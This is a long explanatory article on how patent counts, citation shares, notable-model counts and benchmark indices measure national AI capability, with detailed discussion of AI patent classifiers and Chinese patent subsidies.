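# Patents and citation shares as indicators of national AI capability

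## What the indicators count and what frontier capability means

Patent and citation counts are among the most common statistics for comparing countries in artificial intelligence (AI). A patent lets its owner stop others, for a limited time, from making, using or selling an invention, in exchange for publishing how it works. A citation is a reference in a patent or research paper to an earlier one. Governments, companies and commentators add these up by country, sometimes divide by population, and treat the result as a ranking of who is ahead in AI.

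A country's AI ranking depends heavily on what one counts. China accounted for 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, about six times the US share of 12.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, the yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. But US developers released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese developers 35, according to the full report, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI lists models as notable for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or high citation rates.

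Some copies of the report give 50 US and 30 Chinese models instead of 59 and 35, because Epoch AI updated its database between the two versions. Stanford took the older figures from a snapshot of 12 February 2026 and the newer ones from a snapshot of 22 April. Stanford HAI's web page for *Research and Development* (2026) also gives the newer figures. The worldwide total for 2025 rose by 7 models, from 95 to 102, while the counts for the United States, China and South Korea together rose by 17, so Epoch probably also filled in or changed the countries of some models already on the list. The newer figures are the better ones to use because they are based on fuller data, but the US count is about 1.7 times the Chinese count in both versions.

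### The life of a patent

An invention takes years to appear in patent statistics. One of Stanford HAI's example US patents covers a headset display that uses machine learning to turn images from its outward-facing cameras into a correct three-dimensional view. To protect such an invention, the inventor or their employer first files an application with a patent office, such as the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) or the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA). The applicant and the examiner list earlier patents and papers relevant to the invention, which are called its backward citations.

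Patents are territorial, so a US patent has no force in China. An applicant who wants protection in both countries has to file in both, normally within 12 months of the first filing. All filings for the same invention, in any country, make up a patent family. In an example from Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patent applications*, a robot patent filed first at the European Patent Office and then in China counts as one patent, under the European office.

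Most large patent offices publish an application 18 months after the first filing. The headset application has a 2023 publication number, which suggests a first filing between mid-2021 and mid-2022. Offices publish applications before deciding whether to grant a patent, so a count of applications includes the ones that examiners will later refuse.

The next step is substantive examination, in which an examiner searches for earlier work and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. In China, the applicant has up to three years from filing to request it. An application that passes becomes an invention patent, which can last 20 years from filing. Americans call this a utility patent, a term easily confused with "utility model", which is a shorter and weaker right that China and many other countries offer for incremental improvements. *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data*, an essay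 on the China IPR blog, lists this confusion among the basic errors to avoid. In China, a utility model lasts ten years and needs no substantive examination.

Grant often comes two to four years after the first filing, with wide variation between offices and fields. Stanford lists the headset patent under 2025, which points to a wait of roughly three to four years. The share of applications filed in a given period that end in a granted patent is the grant rate. As a rough identity:

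grants this year ≈ applications from a few years ago × grant rate

A country's patent grants can rise because its applicants file more applications or because a larger share of those applications succeeds, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

Later patents may then cite the headset patent, and each such reference is a forward citation. Stanford HAI found that for most AI patents, the first forward citation comes two to three years after the patent family's earliest publication, and that citation activity levels off after about six years. Because this period starts at publication rather than grant, the first citation can come while the application is still under examination. The headset patent's first citation would typically come in 2025 or 2026, about four years after the invention.

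Because of these delays, patent and model figures from almost the same time describe work from different periods. Many patents granted in 2024 describe work from 2021 or 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, whereas a notable model from 2025 usually reflects very recent work.

The 74.2% is a share of grants, not applications. Stanford HAI counts each patent family once and credits it to the office that issued the earliest grant, wherever the inventors live, so "China" here strictly means the Chinese patent office. The number of US patents behind the 12.1% is 15,290 in the April chapter's text but about 15,920 in its chart. Only the chart's number fits the percentage, and the text seems to have two digits swapped.

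Counting AI patents requires deciding which patents are about AI, and methods differ. Researchers judge a method by its precision, the share of flagged patents that are about AI, and its recall, the share of all AI patents that it flags. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues report a classifier with 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall. About 30 of every 1,000 patents it flags are not about AI, and it misses about 87 of every 1,000 AI patents. Improving recall usually lowers precision, because a looser definition catches more AI patents but also more patents that only mention AI.

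### Papers and their citations

A research paper has a shorter path to publication than a patent because no government office has to process it. Many AI researchers post a manuscript on a preprint server as soon as they finish it, and other authors can cite it from that day. A journal or conference may publish a reviewed version some months or a year later. Citations take time to accumulate, so Stanford HAI cautions that its lists of the most-cited AI papers can shift. Stanford counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science for 2024, compared with 131,121 granted AI patents.

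A country's citation share is the percentage of all citations in a field that go to work credited to that country:

citation share = 100 × citations to the country's work ÷ all citations in the field

Many papers have authors in several countries, so anyone counting papers by country must decide how to divide the credit. If a paper has two authors in the United States and one in China, full counting, which Stanford uses, gives each country one whole paper. Fractional counting splits a single credit between the two countries, either equally or in proportion to their authors. Under full counting, the country totals add up to more than the number of papers. For example, Stanford's ten leading countries and territories collected 155 credits for the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024.

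Citation shares also depend on who is citing. If a country writes 20% of the papers in a field and its authors cite without regard to nationality, about 20% of their references should go to domestic work. If the actual figure is 50%, the extra 30 percentage points are home bias, which means that a country's authors cite domestic work more than its share of papers would predict. Patents show the same pattern. Citation inflation is the broader term for a rise in citation numbers that does not reflect a rise in influence. Home bias can cause it, and so can longer reference lists or a larger number of papers, since each new paper adds references.

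### Yardsticks for frontier capability

Frontier AI capability is the ability of a country's developers to build models that match or nearly match the best in the world at a given time. The definition is relative, so a country can fall behind the frontier without its models getting worse. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023, and a new model of the same quality would be far behind today.

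Counts of notable models are the simplest indicator. Epoch AI's staff select the models by hand, partly at their own discretion, and Stanford HAI describes the list as neither a census of AI models nor a full map of development. Epoch tries to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, which helps to explain why the 2025 totals grew in the spring of 2026. A count also gives the same weight to the best model in the world and to one that barely qualifies, so it doesn't measure how good a country's best model is.

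Benchmarks come closer to that. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and a single one soon loses its value as models approach a perfect score. The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI explains. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on the same numerical scale. In the standard form of such a method, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

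score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure finds the values of C, D and a that together best match all the known scores. Two models can be compared even if they took different tests, as long as other models link those tests. If a third model took both a school-level and a graduate-level mathematics test, its two results help to show how much harder the graduate test is.

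Epoch AI notes that only differences between scores on the index are meaningful. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted into time. In its data from the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0 and Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scores 145.3. At that rate, the gap of 8.7 points equals about seven and a half months of progress. The error ranges of the two scores overlap slightly, so this one pair of models is weak evidence, but Epoch AI found a similar gap over a longer period. Every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

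In Stanford's summary, *Inside the AI Index*, Lynch (2026) wrote that China appeared to have nearly erased the US lead, and that the top US model was just 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Part of the disagreement with Epoch comes from the units, since a few percent on a performance scale can correspond to half a year of work when the field is moving fast. Stanford also has US and Chinese models trading the lead several times from early 2025, while Epoch has no Chinese model in front at any point. Epoch's index draws on many tests and is probably the safer guide to general capability, but both sources put a US model ahead at their latest date.

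Training compute, the third common yardstick, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures an input, and analysts can estimate it even when the developer does not disclose it. Epoch AI uses the term "frontier model" for any model among the top ten by training compute at its release, which differs from frontier capability as defined above. The estimates can be very rough. Epoch expects its "confident" figures to be right within a factor of 3, its "likely" ones within a factor of 10 and its "speculative" ones within a factor of 30. More compute also does not guarantee a better model. Epoch's speculative estimates put the training compute of xAI's Grok 4 at over seven times that of OpenAI's GPT-5, yet Epoch gives Grok 4 a capability score of 147 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

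Several US companies compete for the top position. In Epoch AI's capability scores for the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has 152.0, with overlapping error ranges. A third company, Anthropic, had the leading model in Stanford's comparison in March 2026, as Lynch reported.

### Three questions that one figure cannot answer

Much of the confusion over national rankings comes from failing to distinguish how much AI research a country does, how much others build on that research, and whether the country's developers can build a leading model.

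Patent and paper counts indicate how much research a country does, and by this measure China is clearly ahead of the United States, even allowing for the distortions in the patent data. Citations are meant to capture how much others build on the work, and which country leads depends on the type of document. In Stanford HAI's figures, the United States receives just over half of all forward citations to AI patents, while China has the larger share of citations to AI papers. Only measures of the models themselves directly indicate which countries have the leading ones. The indicators can also give very different results for smaller countries. South Korea and Luxembourg rank first and second in AI patents per head, but South Korea had 8 notable models in 2025 and Luxembourg does not appear on Stanford's chart of them.

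Patents are relevant to capability because they record real technical work, and a country with no AI research would struggle to build a leading model. But the knowledge that goes into such a model may not appear in patent records. A patent requires disclosure, and China IPR points out that firms often keep manufacturing processes and other know-how secret instead. AI developers have similar reasons for secrecy, and Stanford HAI found that the developers of 81 of 102 notable models from 2025 did not release the training code. China IPR also suggests that patents are often more useful for predicting future competition than for describing the present. Inventions take a long time to appear in the statistics, so this is plausible for products and industrial uses of AI, where a patent can matter for 20 years. It is less obvious for frontier models, which can be overtaken within months.

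## How a patent or paper is classed as AI

Neither the USPTO nor CNIPA officially labels patents as AI, so anyone counting AI patents first has to identify them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four ways of doing this to the same US patents, and the largest count was almost nine times the smallest.

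### Four ways of finding AI patents

The simplest method is to search patent texts for terms such as "neural network". Hötte and colleagues used a list of terms covering symbolic systems (programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules), learning algorithms and robotics. They searched each patent's title, abstract, description and claims. The claims define what the patent's owner can stop others from doing.

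A keyword search is easy to run and repeat, but the result depends on which parts of the text it covers. One of Stanford HAI's example patents, from China in 2022, uses machine learning to divide computing power among the services running on a cluster of computers. Its title, "Resource configuration method and device, equipment and medium", contains no AI term, so a search of titles alone would miss it. A search of full descriptions can wrongly include patents that barely involve AI, such as one for a washing machine that mentions neural networks once as an option. Keyword lists also go out of date. *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation* (Gong, Zou et al., 2025) points out that an earlier list of about 50 terms may miss recent work on language processing.

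Another method uses citations to AI research. Hötte's team counted a patent as AI if it cited at least one paper in the AI category of Web of Science, a database of scientific publications. This method needs no list of terms, but it cannot find AI patents that cite no scientific work, and only about a third of US patents granted in 2019 cite any.

Researchers can also use the codes that patent offices assign to each patent to show its technical field. The two main systems are the International Patent Classification and the more detailed Cooperative Patent Classification. In both, G stands for physics, G06 for computing, and G06N for computing based on specific computational models. G06N includes neural networks and machine learning, but also quantum computing, which isn't AI. A patent on an AI system that reads medical scans may carry only codes for image analysis or medicine. A count of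 G06N patents therefore includes some non-AI patents and misses many AI ones. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) adds that codes lag behind new technologies and that offices may apply them inconsistently.

For these reasons, most methods that use codes also use keywords. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and related rights, classes some patents as AI based on a code or a keyword alone, but requires both for others. OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* describes a similar combination, designed to be easy to update as new techniques such as generative AI appear. Stanford HAI searches titles and abstracts, using machine translation where necessary, and adds patents with codes from a selected list. Stanford HAI's description of the method does not give its precision or recall.

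The fourth method is to train a text classifier, a program that learns from examples of AI and non-AI patents. USPTO researchers did this for their AI Patent Dataset, whose 2023 edition covers about 15.4 million US patents and published applications. They divided AI into eight subfields: machine learning, evolutionary computation, natural language processing, speech, vision, knowledge processing, planning and hardware. According to Hötte and colleagues, the USPTO chose the positive examples, called the seed, from patents that several classification systems placed in a subfield. It then used patent families, codes and citations to find related patents, and drew the negative examples, called the anti-seed, at random from the rest. Such a classifier can recognise an AI patent that contains none of the usual keywords, but it is often hard to tell why it flagged a particular patent.

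### How far the methods agree

Hötte and colleagues compared the four methods on US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

| Method | AI patents found | Growth in the latest years |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | Speeding up |
| Citations to AI research | 178,004 | Slowing down |
| Codes and keywords (WIPO) | 158,652 | Speeding up |
| Trained classifier (USPTO) | 595,047 | Slowing down |

The four methods flagged 735,565 patents in total, but all four agreed on only 10,859. That is 1.48% of the total, although the paper gives 1.36%. Some disagreement is inevitable because the sets differ so much in size. Even if the other three methods had flagged every keyword patent, all four would have agreed on only 9% of the total. But only about one in six keyword patents was flagged by all three other methods, which the difference in size cannot explain. The USPTO's set was very large, but it still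 left out about 140,000 patents that another method had flagged.

In 2019, between 3% and 17% of new US patents were classed as AI, depending on the method used. The choice of method can also change whether AI invention appears to be speeding up.

Hötte's team compared the methods by how well each set of patents showed the features of a general purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy as electricity did. They did not test which method was the most accurate. The keyword patents grew fastest and had the widest range of uses, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because a list of currently popular terms will tend to select fast-growing areas. The team suggests that the recent focus on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, may explain the result, and recommends using several methods side by side.

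### A more accurate classifier

Fang and colleagues tried to improve on the USPTO's classifier using the office's own labelled examples. They started with PatentSBERTa, a language model with 109 million parameters that other researchers had trained on patent texts. They trained it further to produce a separate classifier for each AI subfield, which estimated the probability that a patent belonged to that subfield from its abstract and claims. They used 80% of each subfield's examples for training and 20% for testing. They dropped the classifier for evolutionary computation because it had only 128 training examples and found none of the six true cases in its test. Their figures count a patent as AI if at least one of the other seven classifiers flags it.

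The paper reports 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall for its classifier, compared with 40.5% and 37.5% for the USPTO's. The new classifier is probably much better, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the figures come from different tests. For every 100 AI patents in its test, the USPTO's classifier missed about 62 and wrongly flagged about 55 others. Those roughly 117 errors match the 12.8% error rate the paper reports for that classifier only if about 11% of the test patents were AI, compared with 20% in the new classifier's test. The USPTO test may also have been very small, since its figures fit a sample of as few as 368 patents, 40 of them AI.

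Better evidence comes from the patents on which the two classifiers disagree. Fang and colleagues checked whether these patents had strong citation links to the ones that both classifiers called AI. For two groups of patents, A and B, they calculated:

R(A→B) = share of A's citations outside A that go to B ÷ B's share of all patents outside A

The measure of citation links between two groups of patents, A and B, is the average of the values for citations from A to B and from B to A. Random citation would produce a value of 1. In every subfield, the patents that only the new classifier flagged as AI had stronger links to the patents both classifiers flagged than did those that only the USPTO's classifier flagged. Their technical vocabulary was also closer to that of the patents both flagged, except in language processing.

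### Precision outside the test set

The 97.0% precision would not necessarily hold among all patents. The test results in the paper imply the following totals for the eight subfields together:

- 492 of the 2,465 test cases, or 20%, were AI.
- The classifiers found 449 of those and missed 43.
- They wrongly flagged 14 of the 1,973 non-AI cases, or 0.71%.

Precision is then 449 ÷ (449 + 14), or 97.0%. But it depends on how common AI patents are, because a larger number of non-AI patents gives the classifier more chances to make false flags. If s is the true share of AI patents, r the recall and f the share of non-AI patents wrongly flagged, then:

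precision = r × s ÷ (r × s + f × (1 − s))

Suppose only 5% of 100,000 patents belong to a subfield. With the same error rates, the classifier would find about 4,563 of the 5,000 true cases and wrongly flag about 674 of the other 95,000, so precision would fall to 87%.

The rule for combining subfields adds to the problem, because each non-AI patent has seven chances of being wrongly flagged. The vision classifier alone wrongly flagged 5 of its 203 non-AI test cases. If the test cases were typical, the combined false-flag rate could be at most about 5%, the sum of the rates for all seven classifiers. At that rate, roughly a fifth of the patents flagged in 2023 would not be about AI. The actual rate was lower for Chinese patents granted in 2014, since the classifiers flagged only 3% of them, rightly or wrongly.

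Overall precision between 80% and 97% seems plausible if the test cases were typical. But if the USPTO removed patents related to the seed before drawing the anti-seed, as Hötte's team describes, the test contained few of the borderline cases that a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

Gong and colleagues filtered nearly 100 million patent records by code and keyword, had OpenAI's GPT-4 label a sample as AI or not, and used the results to train further classifiers. Half of the data used to train and test the final classifier were AI patents, but the 2,356,204 AI patents in the finished dataset are only about 2.4% of the original records. If a classifier found 97% of AI patents and wrongly flagged 3% of the others, its precision (the share of flagged patents that are AI) would be 97% on the balanced test, but only about 44% where 2.4% of patents were AI.

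Fang and colleagues report no precision or recall for Chinese patents. They trained their classifier on US patents and applied it to English versions of Chinese abstracts and claims. Compared with other Chinese patents, those it flagged as AI had much stronger citation links to US AI patents and more similar vocabulary to them. This shows that the classifier picks out a group of patents related to AI, but a group in which only 70% were truly about AI could well pass the same checks. Measuring the error rates would require hand-labeling a sample of Chinese patents.

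### Nearly the right total from the wrong patents

A classifier with poor precision and recall can still produce a good total, because its two kinds of error offset each other. The number of correct flags equals the flagged count times precision, and also the true count times recall. It follows that:

true count = flagged count × precision ÷ recall

Dividing the precision of the USPTO's classifier (0.405) by its recall (0.375) gives 1.08, the ratio of actual AI patents to flagged patents. If it flags 1,000 patents, only 405 are about AI, but it misses another 675, so the true count is 1,080. The total is therefore only about 7% too low, even though most of the flagged patents are not about AI. The newer classifier's ratio is 1.06, so on these figures its total would be barely more accurate.

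The totals for the United States are similar. The USPTO's classifier flagged 16.6% of US patents granted in 2019, while Fang and colleagues report an average of 16.2% for 2010 to 2023. A total like this may be usable even if the list of patents behind it is unreliable, but working out which companies own AI patents, or how often other inventors cite them, requires an accurate list.

When two countries are compared, the classifier's errors cancel out if its precision and recall are the same for both, and the ratio between the counts is correct. If they differ, the ratio is usually wrong. Fang's team counted 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. If precision were 80% for Chinese patents and 97% for US ones, with equal recall, the true ratio would be 3.1 to 1. If recall were 80% for Chinese patents and 91% for US ones, with equal precision,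 the true ratio would be 4.3 to 1.

Even if a classifier has the same error rates in two countries, it is less precise where AI patents are rarer, because false positives make up a larger share of the patents it flags. In 2014, the classifier flagged 3% of Chinese patents and 15% of US ones, so a larger share of the flagged Chinese patents probably weren't AI patents. By 2023, it flagged 20.5% and 21.2%, so this particular bias should have mostly disappeared. China's AI patenting may therefore have grown even faster than the counts show.

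### Why the ratio of Chinese to US patents varies

Published figures for the ratio of Chinese to US AI patents differ widely:

| Source | Years granted | Patents credited to | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | Office of first grant | 97,990 | 15,920 | 6.2 |
| Fang and colleagues | 2023 | Each granting office | 183,302 | 48,197 | 3.8 |
| Santarlasci and colleagues | 2010–23 | Applicant's country | 220,463 | 80,371 | 2.7 |
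| Fang and colleagues | 2010–23 | Each granting office | 651,629 | 659,504 | 1.0 |

A little under half of the difference between 6.2 and 3.8 comes from comparing 2024 with 2023. According to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, the previous edition of the AI Index attributed about 70% of AI patents in 2023 to China and 14% to the United States, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

The rest comes from the classifier and the counting rule together. Fang's team counts every grant by each office, not just the first in each patent family, so an invention with a Japanese patent and a later US one appears in their US count but not in Stanford's. This probably affects the US figure more than China's, because five of the ten largest holders of US AI patents in their data are Japanese or South Korean companies, such as Canon and Samsung, while the ten largest holders in China are all Chinese.

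Their US count for 2023 may also be too low. They put the total of US patents granted that year at 227,499, but the USPTO granted more than 300,000 utility patents. If the same share of the missing patents were about AI, the ratio would be 2.9 to 1 or lower, even further from Stanford's.

The choice of classifier matters much more over a longer period. Stanford HAI counts only 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010, while Fang and colleagues find an average of about 47,000 a year in the United States alone between 2010 and 2023. Counting rules cannot explain a gap that large, so the classifier Fang and colleagues use evidently covers a lot of older software and hardware that Stanford's method leaves out. Because the United States was ahead in those earlier years, the broader definition raises its total much more than China's.

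Crediting patents by owner is a separate choice. Santarlasci and colleagues credited the patents in Stanford's dataset to the applicant's country, which was unknown for about 17% of them. Their ratio of 2.7 to 1 is far below Stanford's 6.2 to 1, but it covers 14 years, including a period when the United States was ahead. Measuring the effect of ownership alone would require totals by patent office for the same 14 years.

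### What the AI label covers

Most patents classed as AI have little to do with building a frontier model. Stanford HAI's examples include the Chinese patent on allocating computing power and a US system that forecasts natural hazards and maps the infrastructure they threaten. Both use machine learning, so the label is correct, but neither advances general-purpose AI.

National industry can shape the count, as in Denmark, where many AI patents carry codes for energy and wind turbines instead of computing. Stanford measures the overlap between two countries by taking the smaller of their two shares in each technical class and adding these up. If one country has 60% of its AI patents in computing and 40% in wind power, and another has 90% and 10%, the overlap is 60 + 10 = 70%. Denmark's overlap is 52% with the United States and 45% with China, while India and Australia each have an overlap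 of close to 80% with both countries.

The owners are just as varied. Santarlasci and colleagues found that information and communication companies held about 26% of AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023, manufacturers 23%, and universities and other educational institutions 18%. State Grid, China's state-owned electricity company, had 2,075 AI patents, slightly more than Amazon. In Fang and colleagues' data, planning is the largest AI subfield in both countries and natural language processing is the smallest. The subfield closest to today's frontier models, which are mainly language models, is therefore only a small part of either country's total.

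### Sorting papers by topic

To classify research papers, Stanford HAI starts with OpenAlex, an open database of over 260 million publications. OpenAlex uses a model to assign papers to about 4,500 topics based on their titles, abstracts, journal names and citations. Stanford then runs the computer science papers through a second program, the CSO Classifier, which has a much more detailed list of about 15,000 computer science topics, including 2,369 in AI.

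The second program first looks for topic names in the title and abstract, then for words with related meanings. Finally, it removes topics that don't fit the rest and adds broader ones. A paper that mentions a specific type of neural network can therefore also count under machine learning. In 2024, this method classed 40.9% of all computer science publications as AI.

A paper can have several topics, so the published percentages are easy to misread. Stanford HAI reports that machine learning made up 37% of AI research in 2024, but this appears to be its share of all the topic labels in the chart. The same chart shows about 196,000 machine learning papers, or 76% of the 258,000 AI publications that year. Generative AI accounts for about 34,000, or 13%.

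The method also leaves out AI work published in other fields. A paper that uses a neural network to predict protein shapes would not count if OpenAlex placed it in biology, even if the network was a major advance. The publication data cover only papers in English, so AI research published in Chinese is missing.

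## Patents filed for subsidies, targets and promotions

A patent correctly classified as AI may still have been filed partly to obtain a subsidy. Chinese provinces began subsidising patents in 1999, and tax rules, university promotions and national targets also encouraged filing. These incentives raised China's patent counts, but the measured effect of the subsidies is too small to explain China's lead over the United States.

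### How a payment changes what applicants file

In the 2000s, an applicant for a Chinese invention patent typically paid about 3,950 yuan to file (including roughly 3,000 yuan for a patent attorney), 2,500 yuan for examination, and 1,455 yuan on grant (including the first renewal fee). These figures come from *Patent statistics*, a study of patent subsidies by Dang and Motohashi of the University of Tokyo. The total of 7,905 yuan was about $1,200 at the 2021 exchange rate.

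An applicant who cares only about money should file if the expected gain from a grant exceeds the costs that come before the patent office's decision:

p × (V + R − 1,455) > C

Here p is the chance of a grant, V is what the patent is worth to its owner, R is any reward the government pays on grant, and C is the applicant's own cost before the decision. Dang and Motohashi put the chance of a grant at about 50%. Without support, C is 6,450 yuan, so the patent must be worth at least 14,355 yuan. Support lowers that threshold:

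| Government support | Applicant's cost before the decision (yuan) | Reward on grant (yuan) | Patent must be worth at least (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,450 | 0 | 14,355 |
| Filing and examination fees | 3,000 | 0 | 7,455 |
| Both fees and a small reward | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,455 |
| Both fees and a large reward | 3,000 | 15,000 | Less than nothing |

The last row matches the terms in Tibet, which paid both fees in full and offered the largest reward that Dang and Motohashi found. On those terms, a patent with no commercial use would bring an expected profit of about 3,770 yuan. Splitting one invention into several applications is profitable for the same reason. If the split leaves the invention's total value unchanged, each extra application adds about 3,770 yuan, but would cost about 7,180 yuan without support.

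A reward on grant also encourages applicants to narrow their claims, because the government pays the same amount for narrow claims as for broad ones. Adding a condition that a product must meet to infringe the patent makes a grant more likely but makes the patent easier for competitors to avoid. Suppose broad claims are worth 20,000 yuan and have a 50% chance of a grant, while narrow claims are worth 10,000 yuan and have an 80% chance. Without support, the broad claims have the higher expected profit, about 2,820 yuan against 390. On Tibet's terms, the narrow claims do better, at about 15,840 yuan against 13,770.

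Applicants receive filing subsidies early and keep them even if the patent office rejects the application, so they can file a weak idea and never request examination. *Ending Patent Subsidies in China*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, describes applicants who filed for profit because the subsidies exceeded the filing fees, with help from a cottage industry of patent agencies.

### Provinces, tax breaks and universities

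Shanghai was among the first to subsidise patents, and nearly every province had done the same by 2007. According to Dang and Motohashi, 25 of the 31 provinces and equivalent regions in mainland China subsidised filing fees in 2008, 16 subsidised examination fees and 18 paid rewards for granted patents. The rewards ranged from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan in Tibet. By then, Zhejiang and Hunan had replaced their fee subsidies with rewards for granted patents.

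InnoCom, the national tax break for high-technology companies, could be worth far more. A company that qualifies pays 15% corporate income tax instead of the usual 25%, and owning patents helps it to qualify. A qualifying company with a taxable profit of 10 million yuan would save 1 million yuan a year, more than 100 times the cost of obtaining a patent.

Companies can also buy patents to qualify, including ones whose technology they don't need. *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* models the programme and estimates that it lowers the average value of a patent by 321 yuan and total patent revenue by 0.53 billion yuan a year, or about 42% of the level before the subsidy. Trade in patents accounts for about half of the total economic loss. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about how companies and examiners behave.

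University researchers have other motives for patenting. China IPR lists academic promotion, research funding, institutional rankings and degree requirements. A lecturer who needs a patent for promotion may have little reason to care whether a company uses it. In Shanghai, universities and research institutes had commercialised 10.53% of their invention patents, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai doubles high-value patents from 2021 to 2025* (2026). Among companies nationwide, the share of invention patents in industrial use rose from 44.9% in 2020 to 53.3% in 2024, according to CNIPA's *China has Amassed 5 Million Invention Patents, Emphasizing Quality over Quantity* (2025). The gap is large, though the two rates may be defined differently.

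University incentives matter a lot for AI patenting. In the data of Fang and colleagues, five of the ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents are universities, including Zhejiang and Tsinghua. The ten largest holders of US AI patents are all companies.

### The national target for high-value patents

China's government also tracks patents per person. China's cabinet, the State Council (2021), reported that domestic invention patents rose from 6.3 to 15.8 per 10,000 people between 2015 and 2020. The government's target for 2021 to 2025 was 12 per 10,000 people, counting only "high-value" invention patents. The result was 16, according to Xinhua's *Chinese Mainland Reaches 2.29 mln High-Value Invention Patents in IP Quality Pursuit* (2026). The target for 2030 is at least 22, and the figure had reached 16.8 by June 2026, according to China Daily's *Patent push aimed at improving innovation*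 (2026).

A valid Chinese invention patent counts as "high-value" if it has related patent rights abroad, has stayed in force for more than ten years or has won a national award. It also qualifies if it belongs to a "strategic emerging industry", and patents in these industries make up over 70% of all high-value patents. Xinhua's *New-generation information technology accounts for 16.5 pct of China's total valid invention* (2026) shows that these industries include AI. A valid AI patent therefore counts as high-value even if nobody uses it, so officials can raise the number of high-value patents with any AI patents that examiners will grant. Filing abroad and paying renewal fees are better signs of quality because they cost the owner money.

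High-value patents made up 40.2% of China's valid invention patents in 2020 and 43.1% in 2025. The 2020 share implies about 6.4 high-value patents per 10,000 people, so the number per person rose to about two and a half times its 2020 level in five years. Roughly nine-tenths of that growth came from the increase in invention patents overall, and the rest from the larger high-value share. The 2030 target requires much slower growth, about 6.6% a year compared with about 20% a year from 2020 to 2025.

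Cities report the same indicator. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation puts the city's figure at 119.7 per 10,000 people, about 7.5 times the national average.

### How far subsidies raised the counts

The main studies of Chinese patent subsidies cover all fields of technology, not AI specifically. Li (2012), in *Behind the recent surge of Chinese patenting*, found that provincial subsidies led companies, universities, research institutes and individuals to patent more. Dang and Motohashi report Li's estimate as a 60% increase in applications. Li also found that a larger share of applications were granted after the programmes began, and concluded that falling quality might not be a serious concern unless examiners had lowered their standards. But the grant rate could also rise without lower standards if applicants made narrower claims.

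Dang and Motohashi matched patent records to an industrial survey. For 1,419 companies with data on research spending, they estimated how patenting depended on that spending, company size and subsidies. They then predicted patenting with and without subsidies for 86 companies with ten years of data. In 2008, subsidies raised a typical company's applications by 23% and its grants by 26%. The published version, Dang and Motohashi (2015), puts the increase in patent counts at more than 30%. Companies that spent 10% more on research filed about 1.5% more applications, so the counts partly reflected real research.

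The quality analysis covered 60,244 applications and excluded the 12 largest applicants. Filing subsidies reduced the chance that an application led to a grant, while rewards on grant increased it. The researchers measured how narrow the claims were by counting the nouns in each patent's main claim, since extra nouns usually mean extra conditions. A reward of at least 2,000 yuan was associated with only about 2% more nouns, and the statistical evidence for this difference was weak. The figure was about 19% for foreign-funded companies, although the researchers had expected those companies to respond least to local subsidies. These results are weak evidence that applicants narrowed their claims on a large scale, even though doing so for a reward makes financial sense.

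*Could government lead the way?* (2021), which used provincial data for 1995 to 2010, found that subsidies increased the number of patents and improved several measures of their quality, although both effects weakened over time. The studies found that subsidies increased the number of patents, but their findings on quality conflict.

These estimates give a rough idea of how much subsidies could distort AI comparisons. In Stanford HAI's data for 2024, China has 6.2 AI patents for every US one. If subsidies raised China's count by 26%, removing their effect would lower the ratio to about 4.9. Using Li's 60% estimate, which is for applications rather than grants, would lower it to about 3.9. Both estimates are old, and neither measures the effect of the tax break, university careers or the national target. But all the incentives together would have to inflate China's count about sixfold to explain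 its whole lead.

### Novelty and breadth

In *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation*, Boeing, Brandt and colleagues (2025) studied the content of all Chinese invention patent applications from 1985 to 2019, again in every field. They used a language model to convert the text of each patent into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. They then averaged these numbers across each technical field's patents in a given year to find the field's centre, and rated a patent as important if its content helped to explain where the centre moved next.

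The centres moved more slowly over time, which the researchers interpret as a decline in innovativeness. Knowledge from related technical classes also mattered less to patents, a kind of narrowing distinct from narrow legal claims. The number of breakthrough patents, those with the highest scores, kept rising, but its growth slowed from 15–20% a year around 2000 to between a quarter and a third of that rate by 2019.

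Part of the fall in importance comes from crowding. The average patent in 2005 shared its class and year with about 100 others, and by 2019 that number had grown about sevenfold. When so many patents take a field in the same direction, each one accounts for less of the change. The researchers also point to similar declines in innovativeness elsewhere in the world and do not settle how much Chinese policy is responsible.

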